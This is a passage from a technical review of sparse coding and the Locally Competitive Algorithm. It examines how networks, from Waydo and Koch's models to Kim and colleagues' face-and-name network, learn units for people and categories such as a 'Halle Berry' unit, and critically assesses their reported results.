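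Convergence is this slow because the overlap is high. According to *Convergence Speed of a Dynamical System for Sparse Recovery* (2013), LCA approaches its solution exponentially at a rate of (1 − *d*)/τ, where *d* depends on the overlap among the units that become active along the way. With an overlap of 0.8, this is a fifth of the rate for a unit without competitors. Larger steps save time but can make the states overshoot and become unstable.

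An unfinished code can visibly affect the reconstruction. In *WARP-LCA* (Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues, 2024), the light and dark areas of a reconstructed photograph still looked faded after 300 steps. It is more direct to check whether units are still switching on or off, as Paiton did for the last 20% of the steps.

The last choice is the form of the threshold. The soft threshold used so far subtracts λ from every active unit. A hard threshold also silences units below λ but leaves the others unchanged, so it approximates a penalty on the number of active units instead of the sum of their activations. In the example, a hard threshold gives activations of 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is perfect. Kim, Daniali and colleagues call their threshold soft, but their formula is for a hard one.

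With a hard threshold, the network can get stuck in a false minimum. In the example, with a threshold of 0.4, the network can correctly settle with unit 1 at 1 and unit 2 silent. But if unit 2 starts at 0.8 and unit 1 starts silent, unit 2 inhibits unit 1 by 0.64. The state of unit 1 then stays at 0.36, below the threshold, and the network settles on the wrong pattern. With a soft threshold of 0.4, the network has no such second solution.

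Paiton describes an experiment in which this happened with real images. The researchers let a convolutional LCA with a hard threshold settle on an image, disturbed the activations with random noise, and let it settle again. Each time, it ended with a different set of active units. A unit's response to a photograph in such a network can therefore depend on the starting state, so a test of concept units should repeat the inference from several starting states.

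### The cost of inference and attempts to reduce it

A feedforward layer compares the input with its patterns once. LCA also makes this comparison, but must then update the competition between units hundreds of times. Training multiplies this computation because every dictionary update needs new codes.

Most faster methods build on the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which repeatedly takes a step that lowers the reconstruction error and then applies a soft threshold. According to Kasenbacher and colleagues, LCA in discrete steps with a soft threshold is mathematically equivalent to ISTA. In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced learned ISTA (LISTA), which speeds up ISTA by turning a fixed number of its steps into the layers of a network and learning the weights from data. LISTA's codes are only approximate, as are those from the one-pass encoders of SAEs.

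*Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (Fujita, 2026) combines the two approaches in a model with several layers. A LISTA-style encoder makes a first guess, and a few ISTA-style steps correct it. In tests on images, this hybrid gave better results than the encoder alone and was much faster than long iterative inference.

WARP-LCA applies a similar idea to LCA. Kasenbacher and colleagues trained a convolutional network to predict the internal states that LCA reaches after many steps, then started LCA from the prediction instead of zero. Predicting the states worked better than predicting the activations, most of which are zero. The prediction alone gave blurry, greyish reconstructions, but a single LCA step removed most of the discolouration.

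On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, WARP-LCA needed fewer than 100 steps to match the reconstruction quality of ordinary LCA after 1,000. This is a speed-up of more than ten times in steps, although the count leaves out the time needed to run the predictor. After 1,000 steps with a hard threshold, WARP-LCA also had a lower error on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Error, LCA | Error, WARP-LCA | Active units, LCA | Active units, WARP-LCA |
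|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0112 | 0.0086 | 1,275 | 1,232 |
| STL-10 | 0.0133 | 0.0095 | 10,522 | 9,669 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.0413 | 0.0328 | 6,122 | 6,158 |

Kasenbacher and colleagues conclude that the better starting point leads to better minima. That is plausible for a hard threshold, but they set τ to 200 steps, so 1,000 steps cover only five time constants. By then, unit 2 in the two-pattern example would still have an activation of 0.13. Part of WARP-LCA's advantage may therefore be that ordinary LCA had not yet converged. WARP-LCA also improved the results after 100 steps with a soft threshold, for which false minima cannot be the reason. Its advantage shrank at a high λ of 0.85.

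Another approach is to change the hardware. Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke (2026), in *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2*, ran LCA on an Intel chip whose many small cores simulate neurons and exchange messages only when a neuron is active. This suits LCA because inactive units do not inhibit others. The paper compares the chip with a workstation graphics processor (GPU), using 1,000 steps per image on both. The results below are for dictionaries of 16 patterns, and the energy figures exclude each device's idle consumption.

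| Patterns and image size | λ | Time, Loihi 2 | Time, GPU | Energy, Loihi 2 | Energy, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 pixels, at every pixel of a 100 × 100 image | 0.15 | 5.55 s | 0.10 s | 3.46 J | 15.1 J |
| Same | 1.5 | 3.86 s | 0.10 s | 2.00 J | 15.5 J |
| 3 × 3 pixels, at every second pixel of an 800 × 800 image | 0.15 | 0.20 s | 0.10 s | 0.50 J | 23.1 J |
| Same | 1.5 | 0.19 s | 0.10 s | 0.30 J | 26.5 J |

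Across all the settings the researchers tabulated, Loihi 2 used 4 to 89 times less energy than the GPU but took about 2 to 55 times as long. A higher λ saved time and energy on Loihi 2, where fewer active units mean fewer messages, but made little difference to the GPU's speed. Reconstructions on Loihi 2 were often worse, probably in part because the chip stores the states with limited precision. The researchers left out patterns larger than 5 × 5 pixels because these did not work reliably. The energy savings therefore apply to units for small image features, and it is not yet known whether they extend to patterns large enough to cover a face.

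## Learning units for people and categories from images

LCA can compute a sparse code for any input, but what the units represent depends on that input. Units trained on raw pixels become edge detectors. Waydo and Koch (2007), in *Unsupervised Category Discovery in Images Using Sparse Neural Coding*, obtained units for faces, motorbikes and individual people by applying sparse coding to features that already tolerate changes in position and size.

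### Why pixels give edges

Olshausen and Field also tested their method on artificial images, each made by adding together a few known patterns such as stripes, and it recovered those patterns. The edges it found in photographs therefore reflect the photographs themselves, where a small patch often shows little more than part of a contour.

Larger patches alone would not produce concept units, because each pattern in the dictionary is fixed in position and size. A face that moves a few pixels or gets larger needs a different pattern, so covering 100 positions and five sizes would take 500 patterns for one view of one person. In contrast, the same set of edges can be combined to form any face at any position.

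Adding a second layer of sparse coding does not help by itself. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Sparsity-Regularized HMAX for Visual Recognition*, cite an earlier two-layer model that learned only edge-like patterns. To find out why, they measured how 64 edge filters responded to photographs and found that the responses were almost uncorrelated, which left a second layer with no simple regularities to learn. Correlations appeared after max pooling, which keeps only each filter's strongest response within a small neighbourhood.

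HMAX, a 1999 model of the visual pathway, alternates between units that match the input to a template and max-pooling units that take the maximum response over nearby positions and sizes. Suppose a pooling unit covers three positions of the same edge template. An edge at the first position gives the responses (0.9, 0, 0), and an edge at the third gives (0, 0, 0.9). The pooling unit outputs 0.9 for both. After several rounds of matching and pooling, each output unit responds to a fairly complex feature anywhere in the image.

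HMAX has this tolerance by design because it copies each template to every position. *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain* calls this copying biologically implausible.

### Units that are either on or off

Waydo and Koch fed each picture into a later version of HMAX and used 2,000 of its outputs as the input *x* to ten sparse coding units. The templates came from 500 unrelated natural images. For a given dictionary Φ, the best code minimises

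$$\frac{1}{2\nu}\lVert x-\Phi a\rVert_2^2-\sum_i\log\!\left(0.95\,e^{-a_i^2/0.08}+0.05\,e^{-(a_i-1)^2/0.08}\right)$$

Here ν is the assumed variance of the noise in the input, which Waydo and Koch set to 10. The second term replaces the usual penalty with a prior, an assumption about which activations are likely. This prior makes activations near 0 the most likely and those near 1 the next most likely. The resulting penalty is about 0.05 for an activation of 0, about 3.0 for 1, and about 4.2 for 0.64. The absolute-value penalty would be smaller for 0.64 than for 1. Waydo and Koch wanted units that either respond or stay silent, as concept cells roughly do.

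They trained the model by expectation maximization. As in LCA, units compete through the overlap of their patterns, and training alternates between computing codes and updating the dictionary. But each update calculates the best dictionary for the current codes directly, instead of taking a small step towards it:

$$\Phi\leftarrow\langle xa^{\top}\rangle\left(0.1\,I+\langle aa^{\top}\rangle\right)^{-1}$$

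The angle brackets mean an average over the training images, and *I* is the identity matrix. The 0.1 comes from a penalty on large entries in the dictionary. According to Waydo, this direct calculation made training at least ten times faster than making small updates. The model received neither labels nor the number of categories.

### Four experiments and three scores

The pictures came from Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. Three experiments used 40 training and 40 test images per category, and the fourth used ten of each for five individual people. Waydo and Koch ran each experiment ten times from random starting dictionaries and scored the results in three ways:

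- **Best unit:** They treated the best unit for each category as a detector, with the threshold set so that the rates of misses and false alarms were equal. Chance is 50%.
- **Labelled units:** They labelled each unit with its preferred category and assigned each image to the label of the most active unit. Chance is one divided by the number of categories.
- **Unlabelled units:** They treated each of the ten units as a category of its own, then matched units to true categories in the way that gave the highest score. Chance is 10%. A category split between two units lowers this score.

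They compared the sparse network with the first ten principal components of the same features. They also trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns from labelled examples, to estimate how well the features could separate the categories. All numbers in the table are percentages, and each pair lists the sparse network first and principal components second.

| Images | Best unit | Labelled units | Unlabelled units | Supervised, one category against the rest | Supervised, all categories |
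|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorbikes, airplanes, faces | 91.7 / 69.2 | 90.6 / 55.0 | 64.0 / 37.5 | 98.1 | 96.7 |
| The same plus cars | 89.8 / 71.9 | 82.6 / 46.9 | 66.1 / 40.6 | 97.4 | 96.9 |
| Blimps, elephants, ketches, leopards | 77.0 / 69.2 | 63.8 / 47.5 | 41.4 / 36.3 | 88.1 | 81.9 |
| Five individuals | 94.8 / 85.0 | 83.6 / 62.0 | 75.0 / 70.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

The sparse network beat principal components on every score. But for the five individuals, the best principal components reached 85.0%, so much of the separation between people was already present in the HMAX features. The sparse network's advantage was larger with labelled units, where the most active unit must be the one with the correct label. In Waydo's thesis, one principal component detected its preferred person with 90% accuracy, but there was no gap between its responses to that person and its responses to others, whereas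 the sparse units separated on and off more clearly.

Waydo also tried *k*-means, a simpler method that sorts images into a fixed number of clusters around average feature values. Given the true number of categories, *k*-means did better than labelled sparse units on the easy categories, scoring 95.8% against 90.6% in the first experiment and 91.9% against 82.6% in the second. It did worse on the four harder categories, scoring 57.5% against 63.8%.

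Waydo and Koch had expected individuals to be harder to tell apart than categories. They attribute the good result to the photographs, which varied less for one person than for a category such as elephants. The portraits were all frontal views with similar framing, which makes this a much easier test than recognising Halle Berry in a Catwoman mask.

### How often a concept appears in training

In the first two experiments, faces appeared often but no single person did, and the network learned a unit for "face". When the training images showed only five people, each in a fifth of the images, it learned units for individuals. The same model can therefore learn either kind of unit, depending on its training images. Waydo and Koch (2008), in *Unsupervised Learning of Individuals and Categories from Images*, present both kinds as similar to units in the human medial temporal lobe.

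The formula for the dictionary suggests one reason. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for a share *p* of the images, and no other unit is active for those images. Its pattern is then the average of their features, multiplied by *p*/(0.1 + *p*). This factor is two thirds for a person in 20% of the images but only one sixth for a person in 2%, so the rarer person's unit reduces the reconstruction error much less and may not be worth activating. Faces in general appear in more images than any one person does, so a unit for all faces gets a stronger pattern.

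Even if a person appears often, a model may not learn a separate unit for them if they always appear with the same other feature, such as a particular background. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. The learned unit might represent the person, the background or both.

### Units for part of a category

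The units for ketches, a type of sailboat, and the other difficult categories were selective, but their scores were low because each unit responded strongly to only part of its category. One ketch unit responded strongly to about 18 of the 160 test images, although 40 of the images showed ketches. Its area under the ROC curve was still 0.915, because it responded more strongly to most of the other ketches than to most non-ketches.

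Waydo trained the network on web photographs of Jennifer Aniston, Halle Berry, George Clooney and Matt Damon, cropped to the face but with varied poses, expressions and hairstyles. One unit detected Berry with 90% accuracy, but the pictures it missed all showed her with long hair, so it was a unit for Halle Berry with short hair. Across 50 runs, the best units averaged 77.4% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for the supervised classifier.

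When there are more units than people, two units can also come to represent the same person. In a run with 15 units and four people, two units responded to one man's face, and each was the most active unit for 40% of his test pictures. The only clear difference Waydo found was that one unit responded more strongly to brighter pictures.

### More people and other features

For his thesis, Waydo repeated the face experiment with four to ten people and 15 units, averaging over 50 runs. He also replaced HMAX with the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), which describes small distinctive regions by the directions in which their brightness changes. Each of the 2,000 new inputs measured how well one stored region matched any region in the picture.

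| People | Best unit, HMAX | Best unit, SIFT | Labelled units, HMAX | Labelled units, SIFT | *k*-means, HMAX | *k*-means, SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91.9% | 94.0% | 85.6% | 92.0% | 70.7% | 94.1% |
| 6 | 92.7% | 93.6% | 81.6% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 86.7% |
| 8 | 90.6% | 93.1% | 70.0% | 83.7% | 64.0% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 93.0% | 64.1% | 75.7% | 63.7% | 82.6% |

The best unit for each person remained a good detector as the number of people grew. But with more people, a wrong unit was more likely to be the most active, so the labelled-unit score fell. By ten people, the sparse network had no real advantage over *k*-means with HMAX features and was worse with SIFT. Ten is far fewer than the thousands of people and things that a person can recognise.

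SIFT was better for faces but barely above chance for categories. The SIFT features of two motorcycles could differ as much as those of a motorcycle and an airplane, so the motorcycle images did not form a cluster. Sparse coding could find a category only when the features kept its images close together.

Waydo also tested the role of competition by removing the inhibition between units after training on ten people. The accuracy of the best units fell only from 91% to 89%, but many units also responded strongly to other people. Competition therefore mattered more for preventing units from responding to the wrong people than for ranking a person's pictures above others.

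### Sparse coding in every layer

Waydo and Koch applied sparse coding only to the final HMAX features. Hu and colleagues built sparse HMAX, which learns its patterns at every template layer. The model had 36 patterns in the first layer, 100 in the second and up to 400 in the third. When they trained it on aligned pictures of one category at a time, the third-layer patterns mostly looked like whole objects.

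They then trained it without labels on 183 images of cars, elephants, ibises and the faces of ten people, with 50 face images in total. With 160 third-layer units, it sorted test images into 13 categories (the ten people and three kinds of object) with 84.91% accuracy, compared with 7.69% by chance. They used labels after training to name the units, as in Waydo and Koch's labelled-unit score. Even if the network got every car, elephant and ibis right, it must have identified about 65% of the faces correctly. Each person appeared in fewer than 3% of the training images, so units can emerge for people who appear this rarely if there are enough units and the images are similar.

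When the photographs were less uniform, a network needed more units or more examples to learn a face unit. With faces in 10% of the training images, a network with 160 third-layer units learned no face unit, but one with 400 learned a few. With faces in 30% of the images, 160 units were enough to learn at least one face unit.

Hu and colleagues used independent component analysis in these experiments, a related method that computes activations with fixed filters and no inhibition, so the experiments do not show that competition produced the units. They tested competitive sparse coding separately on Caltech-101, a set of images from about 100 object categories. Replacing the sparse penalty with one on squared activations lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, to 63.66%. Sparse inference was almost as accurate with randomly chosen patterns as with learned ones. But a supervised classifier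 used all the features at once in this test, so the results provide little evidence about individual concept units.

### A large network trained on video frames

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a much larger network could learn such units from unselected images. They took one 200-by-200-pixel frame from each of ten million YouTube videos. The network had nine layers and one billion connections, and training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

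The network applied filtering, pooling and contrast normalisation in sequence, three times over. Training minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the pooled outputs. Each pooled output was the square root of the sum of the squared filter responses in its group. Two responses of 1 add about 1.41 to the penalty if they belong to the same group, but 2 if they belong to separate groups. Training therefore tends to group filters that respond to similar inputs, so that a pooling unit keeps responding when the input changes slightly.

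For each unit, the researchers chose the best of 20 thresholds for separating 13,026 faces from 23,974 other images. The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Calling every image "not a face" would give 64.8%, the best unit in an untrained network reached 67.0%, and the best of 100,000 simple image templates reached 74.0%. When the researchers retrained the network without pictures containing detectable faces, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%. Much of the result therefore comes from exposure to faces rather than from size alone.

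The best cat unit reached about 75% accuracy and the best human-body unit about 77%, against the same 64.8% baseline. The face unit also tolerated changes in position and size and some head rotation. But it misclassified nearly one image in five and responded to faces in general, so it was much less specific than the Aniston neuron.

Le and colleagues trained what they called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on pixels. Researchers now more often apply an SAE to the activations of a network trained for some other purpose. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) describes SAEs as among the most widely used methods for finding concepts in networks.

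SAEs still have trouble with rare concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE failed to learn a unit for birds with purple underparts, which appeared in very few of the photographs. SAE units can also cover only part of a concept, like the ketch unit. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested 15 concepts from images and reviews. With one type of SAE, using several units gave the best detection score for 13 of them. But for 12 of the concepts, the best detector overall was a single unit from a Top-K SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active units.

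## Learning one unit for a face and a printed name

Kim and colleagues trained their network on photographs of faces, each paired with a picture of the person's printed name, because a network trained only on faces cannot learn a unit that also responds to a name. One unit came to respond to both Halle Berry's face and her name, even when the network received only one of them.

### Why one joint pattern costs less than two

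If a face and a name occur together and a network receives both as a single input, the sparse coding objective favours representing them with one unit, even though they look nothing alike.

Suppose that a face *f* and a name *n* are vectors of length 1 that always appear together. The input is then the combined vector (*f*, *n*). If the face and the name have separate patterns, reproducing the input takes two units with an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. A joint pattern must also have length 1, so it is (*f*, *n*) divided by √2. One unit with this pattern reproduces the input with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. This is the same saving as with the pattern that covered two pixels. With λ at 0.1, the lowest possible value of the objective is 0.136 for the joint pattern and 0.190 for the separate ones.

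The joint unit also responds to either half of the pair. In LCA, the face or the name alone gives it a feedforward drive of 0.71. If the network has to reconstruct only the face, the best activation for the joint unit is 1.21, which reproduces the face at 86% of its strength. Multiplying the name half of the pattern by the same activation gives the name at 86%, although the name was not in the input.

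The saving depends on the face and name appearing together. If the name is blank and the network has to reproduce both the face and the blank, the joint unit adds an unwanted name. The lowest objective is then 0.316 with the joint pattern and 0.095 with a pattern for the face alone. In Kim and colleagues' training data, every face came with a name.

Real photographs complicate the argument, because Berry looks different in each one while the picture of her name stays the same. The joint pattern can contain only what her photographs have in common, and other units have to represent the rest of each photograph. Even when two photographs share few features, the name they have in common makes the network more likely to use the same unit for both. The name therefore works much like a label, although Kim and colleagues describe the training as unsupervised.

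Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, write a similar preference directly into the training of SAEs. They compute one code for each modality, such as *z* for an image and *w* for its caption, and add the penalty

$$\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

The penalty is √2 if the same unit has an activation of 1 in both codes, and 2 if a different unit has an activation of 1 in each code.

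### How the layers influence each other

Kim and colleagues input each face as a colour photograph of 64 × 64 pixels and each name as a greyscale image of 128 × 16 pixels, printed in 20-point Arial. They used pixels for the names to come closer to real conditions, instead of representing each name by a single 1 in a list of zeros, as language models typically do with words.

The face passes through two layers, V1 and VP1, and the name through one, T1. Both then feed into a joint layer, P1, with 512 units. Including P1, faces pass through three layers and names through two. The layer labels come from *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning* (Springer, Strauss and colleagues, 2018), a later study of how the same trained network responds to small changes in its input.

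Each layer runs LCA. A sparse code is hard to sparse-code again because most of its entries are zero, so other researchers often pool the code first. Kim and colleagues instead pass the units' internal states from before the threshold to the next layer. In the two-pattern example of LCA, unit 2 had an activation of zero but a state of 0.08, so a higher layer would still receive some information about it.

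Each higher layer also reconstructs the states of the layer below, which receives the reconstruction error as feedback. If a unit's state is *u* and the layer above reconstructs it as *p*, LCA's equation gains the term −(*u* − *p*), which pulls the state towards *p*. Without feedback, the unit would settle at *s*, its drive minus the inhibition from other units. The feedback makes it settle halfway between *s* and *p*, at (*s* + *p*)/2, as long as both stay constant. For example, a unit with an *s* of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.6 would be active without feedback. If the layer above reconstructs its state as 0.2, the state falls to 0.5 and the unit becomes silent.

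Kim and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network trained on 50 handwritten and 50 printed characters, all of them either "B" or "13". A handwritten "13" can look like a "B" when the 1 and the 3 are close together. The network has one layer for handwriting, one for print and a joint layer. They gave the network an ambiguous handwritten character, first alone and then with a clearly printed "13". Each time, they measured how far the activations were from the centre of the "B" examples and the centre of the "13" examples.

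| Layer | Input | Distance to "B" | Distance to "13" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Handwriting only | 0.3509 | 0.4211 |
| Joint | Handwriting and printed "13" | 0.5013 | 0.3756 |
| Handwriting | Handwriting only | 0.6123 | 0.6131 |
| Handwriting | Handwriting and printed "13" | 0.4271 | 0.4020 |

With the handwriting alone, both layers were closer to "B". Adding the printed "13" moved both closer to "13". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the change in the joint layer is unremarkable, because that layer receives the printed character and any feedforward network could produce the same change. The handwriting layer has no direct connection to the print, so its change must come from feedback.

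However, feedback had only a small effect in the handwriting layer. The character started almost exactly on the border between "13" and "B", and ended closer to "13" by only 0.025. Its distance to both centres fell by about a third, so most of the movement favoured neither reading. The test also used a single image. Feedback would presumably have pulled the reading towards "13" even if the writer had meant "B".

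In *Effect of top-down connections in Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of feedback by training two-layer sparse coding networks with and without it on four image collections (everyday objects, handwritten digits and two sets of faces). When they varied the first layer's sparsity penalty, feedback lowered the second layer's reconstruction error by an average of 42% to 73%, depending on the collection. The change in the first layer's error ranged from −5% to +7%. The networks with feedback also settled in fewer steps.

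On one set of faces, some second-layer units in the network without feedback seemed specific to particular faces. The units with feedback were more general, and the least used one was active for 0.30% of inputs, compared with 0.16% for the least used unit without feedback. Feedback therefore improved the code as a whole, but it made these units less specific to individuals. The networks received no names, so the experiment does not show what feedback contributes to a unit that responds to both a face and a name.

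### The Halle Berry unit

Kim and colleagues took most of their photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of named faces from the web. They expected faces that appeared often to be more likely to get their own units, so they added pictures of Berry from Google Images and the film database IMDb until they had 370. The final dataset had 5,763 images of 2,189 people. George W. Bush appeared most often, with 530 images, and Berry came second. The other 2,187 people averaged just over two images each. With 512 units in the joint layer, fewer than a quarter of the people could have had a unit to themselves.

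For comparison, the researchers trained a feedforward autoencoder with equivalent layers and a penalty on its activations. Its joint layer adds the signals from the face and the name.

They then presented 75 pairs of Berry's face and name and 75 random pairs from the test set. In the sparse coding network, unit 326 had by far the highest average activation for the Berry pairs, while the random pairs spread their activation over many units. When the network received only faces or only names, nearly all Berry inputs activated unit 326 more strongly than the other inputs did. In the autoencoder, the three units that responded most strongly to Berry did not respond to names and also responded strongly to other people.

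| | Sparse coding network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Joint units that respond to faces and to names | 306 of 512 (60%) | 27 of 512 (5%) |
| Reported sparsity of the joint layer | 20.2% | 47.8% |
| Legible names produced from faces alone | about 70% | about 70% |
| Passes through the training data | 3 | 25 |
| Training time per pair and pass | 6.3 seconds | 0.012 seconds |

Kim and colleagues describe their joint layer as "20.2% sparse", which more likely means that 20.2% of its units are active than that 20.2% are silent, because they present their network as sparser than the autoencoder and report that forcing the autoencoder to be sparser made its reconstructions much worse. About 103 units would then be active for each input in the sparse coding network and about 245 in the autoencoder. By Földiák's definitions, the autoencoder's code is almost dense. The sparse network's activity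 ratio is still at least 20 times Waydo's estimate of 0.2% to 1% for the human MTL. Unit 326 may stand out in its response to Berry, but about a hundred other units also help represent each picture of her.

### Responding to both modalities is not enough

A unit would count among the 306 if it responded to the face of Colin Powell and the printed name of Gerhard Schröder, or to dark backgrounds and long names. Kim and colleagues do not report how many of the 306 units respond to both the face and the printed name of the same person, or how strong an activation had to be to count as a response.

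A large count is also easy to reach when many units are active. A unit that was active for a random fifth of all inputs would almost certainly respond to at least one of 75 faces and at least one of 75 names, even if it represented nothing.

The researchers list three other units they consider invariant, for Bush, Powell and Schröder. To see what each unit responds to, they multiplied every input by the unit's activation and averaged the results. Each average shows a blurred face and a name. But the network received faces and names in pairs, so a unit that responded only to Bush's face would also produce an average containing his name. The researchers show separate responses to faces and names only for unit 326.

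*Learning Aligned Cross-Modal Representations from Weakly Aligned Data* (2016) describes a more direct test on another kind of network. Human raters looked at the five inputs from each modality that most strongly activated each of 100 randomly chosen units. For units with a consistent meaning in one modality, the raters picked at least one matching example from every modality 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a baseline network. Most such units therefore failed the test even in a network designed to align modalities. The 306 units would need a similar check, with a similar baseline. Kaushik and colleagues propose an automatic alternative, which scores a unit by the similarity in meaning between the images and texts that activate it.

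Competition may also explain less of the difference between 306 and 27 than it appears to. In sparse coding, the same pattern determines what activates a unit and what the unit adds to the reconstruction, so a unit that helps to reconstruct both the face and the name receives input from both. An ordinary autoencoder has separate weights into and out of each unit, so a unit can respond only to faces and still help to reconstruct the name. Since every training face came with its name, the name input added little once the face had activated the right units.

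The test with missing names suggests that the autoencoder did work this way. Kim and colleagues removed the name from the input and had each network generate it from the face. Both networks produced legible names in about 70% of cases and failed on the same pictures. The autoencoder must have produced its names from units that faces activate, although only 27 of its units also responded to names. The sparse coding network reconstructed the faces in more detail, but its 279 additional multimodal units did not measurably improve its ability to generate names from faces.

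The 70% figure is hard to judge without knowing who was in the test. If the researchers used the same 150 pairs as before, half of the names were Berry's, and a network that could write only her name would score 50%. Neither network could have named anyone who appeared only in the test set, which could be why both failed on the same pictures.

The sparse coding network differs from the autoencoder in its competition, feedback, shared weights and the 400 steps it runs for each input, so finding out what produced the multimodal units would require changing one feature at a time. Useful comparisons would include an autoencoder that used the same weights in both directions and one trained with the face or the name sometimes missing. Kim and colleagues tested only one autoencoder on one dataset, and they acknowledge that the method needs testing on more data.

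### How well unit 326 recognises Berry

Kim and colleagues report that a threshold on unit 326 alone identifies Berry's face with an accuracy of nearly 90%. This figure means little unless we know what share of the test pictures show Berry. She appears in 6.4% of the full dataset, so a program that always answered "not Berry" would be right on 93.6% of it.

Springer and colleagues divided the data into 4,519 training images, 1,094 validation images and 150 test images. Half of the test images showed Berry and half showed other people, so always answering "not Berry" gives 50% accuracy. A threshold on unit 326 gave nearly 85%, which shows that the unit carries information about who is in the picture. Springer and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on all 512 joint units to recognise her, and unit 326 received nearly twice the weight of the unit with the second-highest weight.

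An accuracy of 85% is still too low for a reliable Berry detector. Suppose the unit misses 15% of her pictures and responds to 15% of everyone else's. In a collection with the proportions of the full dataset, it would respond to about 315 pictures of Berry and about 810 of other people, so nearly three quarters of its responses would be wrong. A higher threshold would reduce these false responses but miss more pictures of Berry.

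The source of the photographs could also have made Berry easier to recognise. Most of her pictures came from Google Images and IMDb, while the other people's came from Labeled Faces in the Wild. If film publicity photographs differ from the rest in lighting, make-up or framing, unit 326 may have learned some of these differences. Adding pictures of other actresses from the same sources as Berry's would have tested this.

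The name is an even easier test. Each person's name has only one picture, in the same font and size, so the 75 Berry pairs all contain the same name picture. The unit only has to recognise that image, and there is no evidence that it would respond to her name in another font or in capitals. Its invariance to modality is therefore real but narrow, because it links many photographs to one fixed pattern of letters.

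Kim and colleagues also repeated the Catwoman test. Unit 326 was more active for Berry as Catwoman than for Anne Hathaway or Michelle Pfeiffer in the same role. Since all three were actresses in costume, this is some evidence that the unit doesn't respond to just any film picture. But the researchers show only a few pictures, and a stronger response to Berry is less convincing than no response to the others would be. Berry is Black and the other two actresses are white, so a unit sensitive to skin colour could produce the same result. Some of her training pictures may also have come from the *Catwoman* film. Unlike the human patient, the network could learn only from pixels and names.

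### Linking two dictionaries through one code

The joint layer is easier to study without the layers below it. Barari and Kim (2021), in *Linking Sparse Coding Dictionaries for Representation Learning*, use a single layer with two dictionaries, one for each kind of input, and a shared set of activations. The objective is

$$\tfrac12\lVert x_1-\Phi_1a\rVert_2^2+\tfrac12\lVert x_2-\Phi_2a\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

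Here *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the two inputs, and Φ<sub>1</sub> and Φ<sub>2</sub> are their dictionaries. Each unit has one pattern in each dictionary, and its activation multiplies both. Mathematically, this is ordinary sparse coding with the two inputs joined into one list, so the argument for joint patterns applies here too. Each additional input requires one more dictionary and one more error term.

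Barari and Kim trained 256 units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and paired each one with the same digit in Arial. After training, they computed a code from a handwritten digit alone and multiplied it by the second dictionary to produce the corresponding Arial digit, much as the larger network produced a name from a face.

They also trained standard classifiers to recognise the digit from the code. The table gives the accuracy for logistic regression and two kinds of support vector machine (SVM).

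| Input to the classifier | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Nonlinear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 91.7% | 85.2% | 92.5% |
| Code from linked dictionaries | 96.3% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Code with units assigned to digits | 95.4% | 95.4% | 97.4% |

Every classifier did better with the codes than with raw pixels. Barari and Kim conclude that linking does not reduce accuracy, but they report no accuracy results for codes from a single dictionary, which are needed for that comparison. Their plots do show the digits in more clearly separated clusters with linked dictionaries than with one. This is expected, because an Arial digit identifies the class just as a label would. The training is therefore unsupervised only in the sense that the labels are pictures, as with the printed names.

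The last row of the table shows a variant where the researchers decide in advance which units represent which digit. They add a third input, a list of 256 zeros and ones. The first 25 entries are 1 for a handwritten 0, the next 25 are 1 for a handwritten 1, and so on. During training, this input drives the chosen units to be active for their digit, so their patterns adapt to that digit. Accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, and anyone who reads the code knows which units to look at.

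This is useful for building a code that people can interpret, but it does not help explain how concept cells arise, because the researchers supply the link between unit and concept. The variant also produces 25 units for each digit instead of one unit per concept. MNIST has only ten classes, all about equally common, so the experiment does not test whether linking works for the thousands of rarely seen people in the face dataset.

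### Later work and sound

Kim and colleagues ended their paper with plans to use sound. They had begun training a network on pictures of text together with about four seconds of raw audio, and they report, without giving numbers, that units invariant to text and audio appeared for several concepts. The US National Science Foundation, which funded the work on linked dictionaries, lists eight papers under the same grant, but neither sound nor a repeat of the experiment with faces and names appears in their summaries. Springer and colleagues' results come from a second analysis of the original trained network, not a replication. In a later model by Kim, Daniali and colleagues, separate pathways for faces and objects compete to reconstruct a picture, but the model does not receive names.

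In *See, Hear, and Read*, Aytar, Vondrick and Torralba (2017) obtained units that respond to sound, text and images, without using sparse coding. They trained a network with separate lower layers for each modality and shared upper layers. The data included the sound and frames of more than 750,000 videos, and millions of image descriptions. One part of the training taught the network to give matching pairs more similar activations than mismatched ones. Another taught it to predict, from a sound or a sentence, the categories that an existing image classifier assigned to the matching picture.

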